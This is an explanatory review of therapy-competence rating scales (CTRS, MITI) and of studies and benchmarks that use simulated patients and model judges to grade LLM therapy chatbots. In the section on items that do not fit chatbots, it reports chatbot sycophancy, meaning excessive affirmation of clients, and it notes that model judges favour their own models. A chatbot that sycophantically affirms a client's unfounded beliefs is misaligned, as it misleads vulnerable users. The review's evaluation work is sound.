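Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck wrote the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) in 1980, and researchers still use it to rate CBT sessions. A rater watches, hears or reads a whole session and scores 11 items from 0 to 6. Six items cover general skills: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing. The other five cover CBT itself: guided discovery, focus on key thoughts and behaviours, strategy for change, application of techniques, and homework. The form, reprinted in the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021), describes the even-numbered scores, and raters use the odd numbers for sessions that fall in between. Three of the items look like this in shortened form:

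| Item | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Sets none | Sets a vague or incomplete one | Agrees on specific problems with the client | Also fits them to the time, ranks them and follows the plan |
| Pacing | Session seems aimless | Some direction, but badly structured or too fast or slow | Uses time fairly well and controls the flow | Tactfully limits digressions and moves as fast as suits the client |
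| Guided discovery | Debates, lectures or cross-examines | Persuades too much, but the client doesn't seem to feel attacked | Mostly uses questions to open new perspectives | Excels at helping clients reach their own conclusions |

"Strategy for change" covers the choice of technique, and "application" covers how skilfully the therapist carries it out. Neither score depends on whether the client changed. A therapist who flawlessly runs an exercise that doesn't address the client's problem should score low on strategy and high on application.

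Young and Beck's manual warns raters about a halo effect, in which a rater who thinks a therapist is good gives high marks on everything. Chatbots that write fluently and warmly seem especially likely to benefit from this.

The scale has two revisions with confusingly similar names, and their scores aren't interchangeable.

| Scale | Items | Points per item | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRS, also called CTS (1980) | 11 | 0–6 | 40 of 66 (61%) |
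| CTS-R (UK, 2001) | 12 | 0–6 | 36 of 72 (50%) |
| CTRS-R (US, 2022) | 11 | 0–3 | 22 of 33 (67%) |

The newest version, the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (2022), replaces much of the rater's judgment with yes-or-no questions. For guided discovery, the rater asks whether the therapist worked towards a shift in the client's thinking, avoided pushing the client into it, and checked afterwards whether it had happened. Three yeses earn 2 points, and earning 3 takes further signs of skill. The questions leave less room for personal impressions, but the scoring is crude. A therapist who completes four of the five agenda tasks gets 1 point, the same as a therapist who completes one.

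### Counting reflections in motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a counselling style, often used in addiction treatment, that draws out a person's own reasons to change. Its standard measure is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code. Raters give a session global scores from 1 to 5 for technique and for the relationship, and also classify and count what the therapist says.

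A client might say, "I know I should quit, but smoking is the only break I get at work." A simple reflection stays close to the client's words: "You know you should quit." A complex reflection adds meaning: "You'd need some other way to get a moment to yourself." A question would be "What would be better if you quit?" Raters also count statements that affirm the client's strengths, stress the client's freedom to choose or seek collaboration. They treat confrontation and persuasion as faults and count those too.

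Two of the scores are calculated directly from the counts. If a therapist makes 12 reflections, 6 of them complex, and asks 8 questions, the share of complex reflections is 50% and the ratio of reflections to questions is 1.5. The usual thresholds for fair and good competence are 40% and 50% for complex reflections, and 1 and 2 for the ratio. This therapist is therefore good on complex reflections and fair on the ratio.

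### Models answering recorded clients

Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, used MITI to compare ten models with addiction specialists. They began with 96 practice transcripts, based on training videos and remembered conversations. Jha, an addiction psychiatrist, rewrote the therapist's lines as well as she could, with no time limit. The ten models then wrote their own versions. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes outranked Jha, though she affirmed clients, supported their autonomy and sought collaboration more often than any model. Jha was also one of the two coders. They weren't told who had written each version, but she may have recognised her own lines.

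The three best models then wrote replies for 34 real sessions that an addiction psychiatrist had held with 30 patients. A combined ranking used the two global scores, the two measures based on counts and a penalty for long replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on 26 transcripts and the psychiatrist on 7.

| Measure on the clinical transcripts | Psychiatrist | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections | 39% | 96–99% |
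| Reflections per question | 1.2 | 2.8–8.7 |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27–46 |

The psychiatrist just missed the threshold for fair competence on complex reflections, which may be due more to the measure's limits than to the psychiatrist's skill. Jha and colleagues point out that "yeah" can be the most natural and helpful response but receives no code, while a complex reflection counts towards competence. They also note that earlier researchers considered a very high share of complex reflections a fault.

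In this study, the models replied to fixed client lines rather than running their own sessions. Before each reply, the model saw the original conversation, without its own earlier replies. In one published excerpt, a client describes a father who drank spirits undiluted, and the psychiatrist asks whether the client had wanted to do the same. The client says no, explaining that they preferred sport and stayed away from alcohol and cigarettes until graduation. Where the psychiatrist asked that question, Gemini reflected on how disturbing the memory must be. In its next turn, it reflected the client's choice of sport over alcohol, which was in the conversation only because the psychiatrist had asked.

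Live conversation may be harder for language models. Jha and colleagues cite a study by Oster and colleagues in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors. It scored 2.5 for technique and 2.7 for the relationship, below the thresholds for fair competence of 3 and 3.5. Jha and colleagues suggest that Oster's simpler prompt could explain the gap between the two studies, but the different model and the live setting could too.

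Two other psychiatrists tried to distinguish the human versions of the practice transcripts from the model versions. They were right 56% of the time, less than the 67% they would have scored by answering "AI" every time. So the models' replies looked plausible in context, but this doesn't show that they would help a client change.

Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for CBT in *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. They transcribed 17 YouTube videos in which licensed professionals role-play sessions with actors, and had five small models write the therapist's next line, each with and without passages from CBT tutorials. GPT-4o, rather than a human rater, scored the results on six of the CTRS items. The table compares the therapists' scores with the best score any model achieved on each item in either set-up.

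| Item (0–6) | Therapists | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.88 | 3.53 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 4.35 | 3.76 |
| Collaboration | 3.18 | 2.82 |
| Guided discovery | 3.41 | 3.88 |
| Focus | 3.53 | 3.06 |
| Strategy | 3.29 | 2.71 |

The therapists scored higher on everything except guided discovery, even though the model column shows the best of ten results each time. On guided discovery, the model's lead was 8 points in total across 17 sessions. The therapists' scores were still surprisingly low, averaging 3.61 per item in videos they chose to publish, just below the CTRS pass mark of 3.64 per item. Either the videos don't show complete sessions or GPT-4o marks harshly.

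Bedi and colleagues also conclude that models are limited in conveying empathy, but their separate empathy scores, which run from 0 to 2, are more mixed. GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the therapists on expressing warmth (0.34 against 0.18) and on exploring the client's feelings (1.94 against 0.91). The therapists scored higher than every model on showing that they had understood those feelings, but they still scored only 0.19.

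### Live sessions with people

In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot conduct complete CBT sessions with 65 young adults in mild to moderate distress. Dolan (2026) describes the set-up in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*. Each student had one 30-minute session and exchanged an average of 49 messages with the chatbot. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and signalled when the chatbot should move from building rapport to understanding the problem, then using a technique, and finally closing the session. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the original 66-point scale.

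The chatbot reached the pass mark of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in a meta-analysis of 18 earlier studies. This comparison depends heavily on which of those studies are included. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, with negative figures where the chatbot did worse.

| Human studies | Number | Difference |
|---|---|---|
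| All in the comparison | 17 | −0.30 |
| High quality | 6 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Medium quality | 5 | +0.52 |

The chatbot's overall deficit must therefore come from the six remaining studies, which are presumably the low-quality ones. If every study counted equally, the difference in those six would have to be about −1.2. This makes the evidence that the chatbot is slightly worse than human therapists weak. The evidence that it is as good as them isn't much stronger, because the humans had different clients and different raters, and the chatbot's raters knew they were rating an AI.

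The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but worse on identifying key beliefs, guiding discovery and adapting techniques to the person. This is nearly the reverse of Bedi and colleagues' result, where the models did better only on guided discovery. A model that only has to write the next line can seem to guide discovery by asking a single open question, but in a live session the therapist also has to use the answer. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also differed in their models, raters and human comparisons.

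A direct comparison under equal conditions would avoid some of these problems, and Acevedo and colleagues came close to one. According to Psychiatric News (2025), a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each held a 45-minute text session with a role-playing patient, working from the same scenario. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees rated the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved. Of the raters, 43% judged the psychiatrist very skilful and 16% said the same of ChatGPT. Because there were only two transcripts (American Psychiatric Association, 2025), the ratings show quite precisely which session professionals preferred but little about how either therapist usually performs. ChatGPT-3.5 was also already an old model at the time.

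Clinicians can also review sessions without a scale. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), 19 people used a GPT-4 chatbot that took them through cognitive restructuring, and four mental health professionals then read the logs. They found that the chatbot could follow the steps, ask Socratic questions and validate feelings, but that it also gave advice, misread cues, was too positive and created an imbalance of power with the user. The sample was too small to show how common these faults are, but open-ended review can reveal faults that a scale has no item for.

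### How well raters agree

Agreement between raters varies widely across studies. Roth and colleagues had six experienced CBT tutors independently rate 25 videos of trainee therapists on the CTS-R. Their agreement was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. On a CBT course at King's College London, pairs of tutors using the same scale reached 0.81 for standardised role-plays and 0.93 for sessions with real patients.

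The tutors' training explains only some of the difference. Roth's raters had used the scale for years and met annually to keep their marking consistent. The King's tutors practised by blind-marking recordings and had their consistency checked throughout the year. One of Roth's six raters was a temporary staff member who had missed the usual checks, and excluding her ratings raised agreement to 0.52.

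The choice of sessions matters as well. Both studies report the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between sessions:

ICC = S² / (S² + E²)

S is the standard deviation of the sessions' true quality and E is the standard deviation of the raters' errors. If E is 3 points and S is 6, the ICC is 36 / 45 = 0.80. If E stays at 3 but the sessions are more alike, with S at 3, the ICC falls to 9 / 18 = 0.50. The King's sample mixed sessions from before and after training, and average scores rose from 28 to 38 over the course. Roth's sample contained only sessions by therapists in training, which probably narrowed the range.

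Raters who agree closely within a team may agree less with outsiders. At King's, agreement with outside markers was 0.71 to 0.74. Roth and colleagues cite a trial in which raters from the research team agreed at 0.94, but adding one outside expert cut the figure to 0.47. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes a good way to rate chatbots. Two CBT practitioners watched Beck Institute training videos together and discussed the scale, then rated sessions independently without knowing which model had produced them. Both were co-authors, though, so an outside expert might still rate the same sessions differently.

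Roth's raters also explained their scores, and some of their disagreements were reasonable. When a therapist used a skill well at one point and badly at another, some raters averaged the two and others went by the best or worst example. When a therapist correctly set up an exercise about something unimportant to the client, some raters gave high marks for the set-up and others gave low marks for the topic. A chatbot that applies a textbook technique to the first thought a client mentions would divide raters in the same way.

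Scores on single items are even less reliable. In the study that introduced the CTS-R, Blackburn, James and colleagues found adequate agreement on average, but agreement on individual items varied widely between pairs of raters. A claim that one model is better on a single item, such as guided discovery, therefore needs more evidence than a claim that its total score is higher.

Suppose that total scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, about what Herbener and colleagues' figures imply. With an ICC of 0.42, a rater's errors have a standard deviation of 7 × √0.58, or 5.3 points. If two sessions are each rated once, rating error alone gives the difference between their scores a 95% margin of about 15 points. With an ICC of 0.93, the margin is about 5 points.

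Averaging over many sessions helps. For two models with 50 sessions each, the margin on the difference between their averages is

1.96 × 7 × √(2/50) ≈ 2.7 points

That is still larger than the 2.2-point gap between Herbener's chatbot and the human average. More sessions won't help if one team rates model A and a stricter team rates model B. The same raters need to score both models, with the transcripts in mixed order and the models' names removed.

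Scores also depend on the client. When tutors rated King's trainees on both a role-play and a real session at around the same time, the two scores were only weakly correlated (0.17 to 0.31). Tutors agreed well about each session, so rating error can't be the main reason. A therapist who does well with an actor may not do equally well with a patient, and there is no obvious reason to expect models to be more consistent.

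### Items that don't fit a text chatbot

Some of the criteria are impossible to meet in a single text session. On the CTRS-R, a therapist can score more than 1 point for the agenda only by linking the session to the previous one, for the action plan only by reviewing the last plan, and for pacing only if the session lasts 40 to 60 minutes. The descriptions of the top scores for understanding and interpersonal effectiveness mention gestures and expressions. Read literally, these rules limit a chatbot to 25 of the 33 points in a first session of 30 minutes. A chatbot that performs adequately on every item in such a session gets 2 points on eight items and 1 on the other three, for a total of 19, which is below the pass mark of 22.

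A human therapist conducting the same session by text would face the same limits, which is a good reason to test both that way. The original CTRS is more flexible because raters may ignore a description that doesn't apply and use general labels from "poor" to "excellent" instead, but the score then depends more on the rater.

Many AI studies drop awkward items. *DMT-CBT* (2026) uses the same six items as Bedi and colleagues, on the grounds that raters can reliably observe them in generated dialogue. The five missing items are agenda, feedback, pacing, application of techniques and homework. Dropping agenda, pacing and homework in particular removes much of what distinguishes a session test from a test of single replies. The six-item total also can't be compared with the pass mark of 40.

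The scales also lack items for faults that are more typical of chatbots than of therapists. In Dolan's report, Herbener suggests that assessing chatbots may require new methods that cover sycophancy, the tendency to affirm users too much. Sycophancy may even raise scores on the existing items, since a therapist has to make positive statements about the client's character to earn the top score for interpersonal effectiveness on the CTRS-R. The professionals who read the cognitive restructuring logs saw excessive positivity as a problem. A tester could keep the item and separately count how often the chatbot agrees with a claim the client has given no evidence for, such as "She ignored me because I'm boring."

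## Automating session tests with simulated patients and model judges

Herbener's 65 live sessions needed volunteers and trained raters, which a developer can't arrange for every new version of a chatbot. Language models can do both jobs cheaply. In one training run for *TherapyGym*, one model played the patients and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded 17,920 short sessions for about $576, or three cents each.

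An automated session test usually works like this:

1. The tester writes a patient profile. For the client whom Maya passed in the corridor, it might include the core belief "I am unlovable" and a habit of changing the subject when upset.
2. A language model plays the patient, with the profile in its prompt.
3. The tested model plays the therapist. It may get some background on the patient, but it shouldn't see the scoring criteria.
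4. A third model, the model judge, reads the transcript and grades it against written criteria.
5. Clinicians grade a sample of the same transcripts, so that the tester can see how well the judge agrees with them.

A tester can get scores without the fifth step, but then can't tell what they are worth.

### Building a patient from a cognitive model

*PATIENT-Ψ* builds each patient from a version of Judith Beck's case diagram that has the core beliefs filled in and covers one situation instead of three. Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 of these cases, drawing on GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of therapy transcripts. For each case, they chose suitable conversational styles from a list of six: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, off-topic and eager to please. A reserved version of the client in the corridor might say only "She walked past. It's fine", and the therapist would have to draw out the rest.

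Twenty mental health practitioners tried PATIENT-Ψ's simulated patients and a plain GPT-4 patient given only a general description of depression or anxiety. They favoured PATIENT-Ψ for realism by 1.3 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They found the plain version too forthcoming, and one compared it to "doing therapy with a therapist".

The tester knows the simulated patient's beliefs in advance, so nobody has to infer an answer key from the text, but the beliefs still have to come through in the conversation. When GPT-4 identified patients' core beliefs from the practitioners' sessions, its F1 was 0.80 on the three broad groups and 0.48 on the nineteen narrow beliefs. The practitioners scored 0.77 and 0.44. A tester who marks a therapist model on the narrow beliefs should therefore first find out how often a good clinician can identify them. The cases are also unbalanced, since 94 of the 106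 patients have a "helpless" belief and only 15 have a "worthless" one.

### MindEval

Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) worked with clinical psychologists to design a complete test, *MindEval*. They sampled patient details such as age, personality and symptoms, and used GPT-5 Chat to turn each set into a four-paragraph life story. Claude Haiku 4.5 then played 50 of these patients. Each conversation had 20 messages after the patient's opening "Hello", a length that takes a person about 20 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each full transcript from 1 to 6 in five areas. The scores for two of these areas appear below with the overall average.

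| Model | Average of five areas | Ethics and conduct | AI-specific communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.83 | 4.58 | 3.11 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.76 | 4.53 | 2.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.68 | 4.35 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5 | 3.60 | 4.51 | 2.59 |
| Gemma3 12B | 3.43 | 4.18 | 2.77 |
| Gemma3 27B | 3.35 | 4.01 | 2.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.16 | 2.31 | 1.75 |

All twelve models tested averaged below 4, though they date from 2025 and newer models may do better. The tested models were weakest in AI-specific communication, which covers faults such as wordiness and unnatural phrasing. Their replies averaged more than ten sentences. One psychologist objected that a model had offered four options to a patient with severe depression and little energy, who would have struggled to choose.

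Scores were up to 5% lower with severely depressed or anxious patients than across all patients. Pombal and colleagues also extended the conversations from 20 messages to 40 and found that scores fell considerably in every area. They take this as a sign that the therapist models can't sustain their performance in longer conversations. That may be right, but the simulated patient also has to stay in character for twice as long, and the judge has twice as much text to find faults in. To separate these explanations, a tester could have clinicians grade the first and second halves of the long conversations.

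### TherapyGym

TherapyGym simulates patients using PATIENT-Ψ's cases and grades each session on the 11 items of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. It also has yes-or-no flags for four safety failures: giving medical advice and failing to address a crisis, abuse or trouble with everyday functioning. Each session has only ten messages, five from each side, which leaves little room for setting an agenda or assigning homework.

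Its most reusable part is TherapyJudgeBench, a set of 116 simulated sessions with 993 ratings by two CBT practitioners. Anyone who wants to use a new model as a judge can have it rate these sessions and compare its ratings with the practitioners'.

The project also used the judge's grades as a reward for training Qwen3-4B, a small model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's average grade for the model's CBT skills rose from 0.16 to 0.59. The practitioners, who didn't know which sessions came from the trained version, gave averages of 0.15 before training and 0.57 after. The reward also included a penalty for safety violations, and the violation rate fell from 38% to 13%. When the model was trained without the penalty, its skill grade still reached 0.53, but its violation rate rose to 43%.

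### PsychePass

When judges grade one transcript at a time, many models get nearly the same score. In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) therefore have the judge compare two models' sessions with the same client and pick a winner on each of 12 skills.

The client follows a script through five stages, from building trust to a final review, over 40 to 50 turns. At set points, the client says something that calls for a particular skill. For example, a client who wishes they could talk to their dead father gives the therapist a chance to use the empty chair technique, in which the client speaks to an imagined person. The question "Remember that conflict with my brother?" tests the therapist's memory. The script ensures that every model faces every challenge, but it also moves the client to the next stage regardless of how well the therapist has done.

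Twelve models met 100 clients each and then competed in a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs models with similar records. Four rounds of six matches replaced the 66 needed for every model to meet every other. Chen and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, a method from chess in which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings, so a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning.

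GPT-5.2 came first with 143, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 138 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 134. The six models made for counselling took the bottom six places, with ratings from 90 down to 44. The published ratings greatly understate the gaps between models, so the order is easier to interpret than the points. EmoLLM, in last place, won less than 5% of its battles overall, whereas the formula predicts that it would win 36% against GPT-5.2 and 48% against the model just above it.

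A high score on one skill can also reflect what the test's designers value. GPT-5.2 got its highest rating, 208, for making suggestions, but in MindEval one psychologist complained that the models offered all the solutions themselves without first asking the patient for ideas.

### How simulated patients differ from real people

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared people with simulated depressed patients. The simulations used 14 set-ups, combining seven language models with two ways of writing the patient's instructions, one of which was PATIENT-Ψ. The people wrote an average of 18 words per message, while the simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319, depending on the set-up.

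The simulated patients also recovered too fast. In the human conversations, more than 40% of patients were still stuck in their problem throughout the first 16 turns. Most simulated patients had begun to reflect on their problem or change by about the third turn, and their positive messages were increasing by the fourth. A language model counselled the simulated patients, which may explain part of this difference. The human conversations were also acted or crowdsourced, so they may not perfectly reflect real therapy.

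A more capable model didn't reliably make a better simulated patient. The best set-up used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss also beat the 120-billion one with both kinds of instructions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that stronger models sound too coherent and self-aware. When 20 mental health professionals judged which of two conversations sounded more like a real patient, their majority choice matched the PSI-Bench ranking 92% of the time. The set-ups in each pair were at least four places apart in the ranking, so this result supports the broad order but not the exact ranks.

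*The Average Patient* (2026) examines a subtler problem, the lack of variety among simulated patients. It compares 17 models with real people on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which rates nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. Two people with the same total can have very different symptoms. One may hardly sleep, while the other sleeps well but feels worthless. Simulated patients tended to report moderate levels of every symptom. Among those with totals from 15 to 24, at least 99% reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with 47% to 62% of real people in the same range.

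A simple inequality explains why short profiles produce such similar patients:

variety of answers ≤ information in the profile + randomness of each answer

A profile that names only one of four levels of severity carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, and the models' answers to a given profile did not vary much. Longer profiles added less variety than they could have. A set of 400 published client descriptions carries up to 8.6 bits, enough for every client to answer differently, but only 43% to 68% of the models' sets of answers were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people with the same totals.

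Actors may avoid this problem. In a study of post-traumatic symptoms, students told to fake an injury answered "not at all" about 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. The 17 models gave that answer at most 37% as often. Only 39 students faked an injury, but the gap is large.

This uniformity can make a test useless. In *The Average Patient*, an interviewer model judged which symptoms each simulated patient had. With patients based on real people's answers, it judged 96% to 98% of symptoms correctly, while a program that always answered "present" would have scored 81%. With patients given only a severity label, almost every symptom was present, so the scores couldn't be used to distinguish the interviewer from the program. Building patients from real symptom profiles restored half to two-thirds of the natural variation.

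The severity label was also unreliable. Models told they were mildly depressed had a median PHQ-9 total of 12, which is in the moderate range. If MindEval's milder patients also had more severe symptoms than intended, that could be one reason severity made so little difference to its scores.

### What a cooperative patient does to the scores

The psychologists who worked on MindEval noticed that its simulated patients shared information quickly and accepted suggestions straight away. Suppose two therapist models talk to the client from the corridor example. Model A asks what else might explain why Maya didn't stop. Model B says, "That's mind reading. She was probably busy." A real client might think about A's question but answer B with "You don't know her." If a simulated patient tells both models "You're right, I hadn't thought of that," both transcripts show the client gaining a new perspective.

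The judge may then credit B with an insight that B did nothing to bring about. The simulated patient's cooperation helps the worse therapist more, so it can change the ranking, whereas adding the same half point to every model's score would not. The test also can't measure how well a model repairs the relationship after a patient feels dismissed, because this patient never does.

When Pombal and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-5 as the simulated patient, 57 of the 66 pairs of therapist models kept their order. Changing the patient model is a sensible check, but the result is reassuring only if the two patients aren't cooperative in the same way. PATIENT-Ψ's upset and reserved styles offer a better check, because a tester can give the same patient several styles and see which therapist models do worse.

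### How well judges agree with clinicians

In MindEval, four psychologists rated conversations between 20 simulated patients and three therapist models. Pombal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of conversations that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 between pairs of psychologists, and from 0.16 to 0.42 between the model judge and each psychologist. It was 0.38 between the judge and the psychologists' average rating, which means that, ignoring ties, the two put about 69 in 100 pairs in the same order. It seems fairer to describe the judge as about as good as another psychologist, on a task where psychologists often disagree, than to call this a strong correlation, as Pombal and colleagues do.

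Agreement can be higher when the criteria are more concrete. VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal, using specific criteria such as whether the chatbot asks directly about safety. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' and model judges' ratings of 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. The main model judge, GPT-4o, reached 0.81 with the clinicians' majority rating. The higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o rates better than a clinician, because the majority rating of three people is more stable than one person's rating. With GPT-4o counted as one more rater among the clinicians, agreement was 0.76.

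For a safety test, the number of dangerous replies the judge misses matters more. The clinicians' majority rating was high potential for harm 106 times, and the four judges that Bentley and colleagues tried each missed between 16 and 24 of these. Each judge gave nearly the same ratings when it graded the conversations again (alpha of at least 0.92), so rerunning a judge would not catch most of its mistakes.

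As a judge, GPT-4o had an agreement of 0.92 with the clinicians on conversations with the GPT-4o chatbot, but 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. The difference is uncertain because each chatbot had only 30 conversations. But in practice ratings, the clinicians had also agreed less with each other about chatbots with longer, more complicated replies. A judge that did well on older chatbots may therefore need to be checked again when the style of replies changes.

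### Biases in the judge

Some judges favour their own model. When GPT-5 replaced Claude as the judge in MindEval, GPT-5's rank as a therapist improved in 72% of conversations, by 1.58 places on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, ranked itself slightly lower than Claude had. These comparisons can't show whether Claude favours itself, because Claude's rankings were the baseline.

Presentation order affects head-to-head judging. In PsychePass, the session shown first won 56.8% of battles and the second won 37.5%. Judging each pair in both orders gives the two models the same advantage, but the order still decides many close battles. Chen and colleagues reduced the gap to 47.4% against 46.0% by splitting sessions A and B into stages and alternating them: A's first stage, B's first, B's second, A's second, and so on.

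Judges also differ in strictness. In TherapyGym, three judges graded the same 30 sessions by the untrained model, and their average scores were 0.19, 0.31 and 0.44. Scores from different judges therefore can't be ranked together. All three judges still scored the trained version much higher.

Adding length or jargon to sessions barely changed the scores from TherapyGym's judge. The average for 320 sessions was 0.232 in their original form, 0.228 with added CBT terms, and 0.227 when they were lengthened without those terms. In MindEval, limiting therapists to fewer than four sentences per reply raised the average score, although the best models' scores fell.

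A model can also be a poor judge of how realistic a simulated patient is. GPT-4 and Llama 3 both rated the plain GPT-4 patient as more realistic than PATIENT-Ψ, but the practitioners thought the opposite.

### A good average can hide a bad skill

TherapyGym's judge had an average correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' ratings. The table shows the rank correlation for each skill and adds results for o3-mini, another judge given the same instructions and examples.

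| Skill | Practitioners with each other | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Feedback | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Understanding | 0.43 | 0.55 | −0.13 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Collaboration | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Pacing | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Focus | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Strategy | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Homework | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
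| *Average* | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

o3-mini's average of 0.43 suggests a mediocre judge, but it was the best of all on focus and worse than useless on understanding. The practitioners' figures come from only 23 sessions that both had rated, so they are rough.

The table omits two skills, guided discovery and applying CBT techniques. The practitioners agreed so little when rating them (alphas of 0.23 and 0.35, respectively) that the project left both out of the training reward. That is reasonable for training, but a ranking without them omits much of what makes a session CBT. The judge's scores for both skills rose sharply after training, but the practitioners disagree too much to confirm those gains.

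Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The judge and the practitioners gave the trained model almost the same average score, 0.59 and 0.57, but the judge scored it lower than the practitioners did on homework (0.17 against 0.36) and higher on interpersonal effectiveness (0.78 against 0.67).

The safety flags show the same problem. The judge found 90% of violations on average across three categories, but that average includes a perfect score for abuse, which occurred only twice. For crises, it found 21 of 26 and raised 31 false alarms.

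Easy comparisons can also raise a judge's average agreement with humans. For PsychePass, two counsellors decided which of two models had done better on particular skills. The judge's kappa with the counsellors was 0.96 to 1.00 when a model from the top six was compared with one from the bottom six, but about 0.57 when both came from the top six. The counsellors still agreed with each other at 0.85, so the judge missed real differences. This matters because people choosing a chatbot mostly compare strong models.

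### Checks to run before trusting a ranking

Suppose a new chatbot beats the old one by 0.2 points on a test like MindEval. The developer could run these checks before believing it:

- Put two bad therapists through the test. One replies "That sounds hard. What else might explain it?" to everything, and the other tells patients which distortion they have and what to think instead. If either scores close to the real chatbots, the patient is too cooperative or the judge too lenient.
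- Ask clinicians to read the conversations without the profiles and describe the patient. In VERA-MH, their ratings of suicide risk matched the profile 72% of the time, and their ratings of how openly the user disclosed it matched only 37% of the time.
- Run each profile with both an agreeable patient and a sceptical one, and report the scores separately. Include some patients whose upsetting thoughts are correct.
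- Grade the same transcripts with a second judge from a company that has no model in the ranking. Changing the judge in MindEval reversed the order of six to nine of the 66 pairs. If the developer trained the chatbot on a judge's grades, that judge shouldn't also decide whether it improved.
- Have at least two clinicians compare the old and new chatbots skill by skill, without knowing which is which. For dangerous replies, count how many the judge missed instead of relying on overall agreement.
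- Calculate the margin of error from the differences between patients. If the new chatbot's lead has a standard deviation of 0.6 points from patient to patient, 50 patients give a margin of 1.96 × 0.6 / √50, or about 0.17. The lead of 0.2 is then only just larger than chance would explain, and halving the margin would take 200 patients.

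## Deciding whether a higher score means clinical benefit

Training a chatbot to name cognitive distortions more accurately helps clients only if it then responds to them better and those responses improve their recovery. Each step needs its own evidence, because a chatbot that names distortions correctly can still reply badly, and a client can have a skilful session and be just as depressed a month later.

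### Do higher scores go with better replies?

Vu and colleagues, whose trained versions of Llama-3-8B appeared above in the distortion and belief tests, also had therapists judge some of the results. They began with questionnaires and background data from 2,090 people in Germany, with and without major depression. Seven larger language models turned these profiles into synthetic CBT sessions, with one copy of the model playing the therapist and another the client. Vu and colleagues then trained a separate copy of Llama-3-8B on the sessions from each model. The table gives macro F1.

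| Test | Original Llama-3-8B | Seven trained versions | Version trained on Gemma's sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounselingBench (exam) | 53% | 40–51% | 48% |
| CBT-CD (distortions) | 30% | 27–35% | 35% |
| CBT-PC (broad beliefs) | 69% | 67–74% | 71% |
| CBT-FC (narrow beliefs) | 43% | 31–37% | 35% |

Five of the seven versions improved on distortions and five on broad beliefs. All seven got worse on the exam and on narrow beliefs.

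Experts then compared single replies to the hard questions from CounselBench, without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the version trained on Gemma's sessions to the original model and to two other counselling models, although two of its four test scores had fallen. Vu and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks miss what their training data adds. That may be right, but they chose this version for its good benchmark scores and didn't have experts judge the other six versions, so the comparison can't show whether a version with lower scores would have written worse replies.

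The experts also disagreed at times about what a good reply was. In one example, a parent asks whether it is fair that their adult daughter wants space. The trained model asked what being "involved" meant to the parent, while a rival model advised respecting the daughter's wishes. One expert chose the trained model's reply because it was more like therapy, but the other chose the rival's because this parent might need to hear about boundaries first.

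It is unknown whether the training improved whole sessions, because the experts rated 35 sessions written by the seven larger models and none by the trained versions. The ratings can still be used to check whether training on better sessions leads to better scores. The experts' average ratings ranged from 11.3 to 15.3 out of 18. Across the seven models, the correlation between the rating of a model's sessions and the score of the version trained on them was 0.31 for distortions, 0.00 for the exam, −0.26 for narrow beliefs and −0.42 for broad ones. With only seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to stand out from chance, so these figures don't establish a relationship in either direction.

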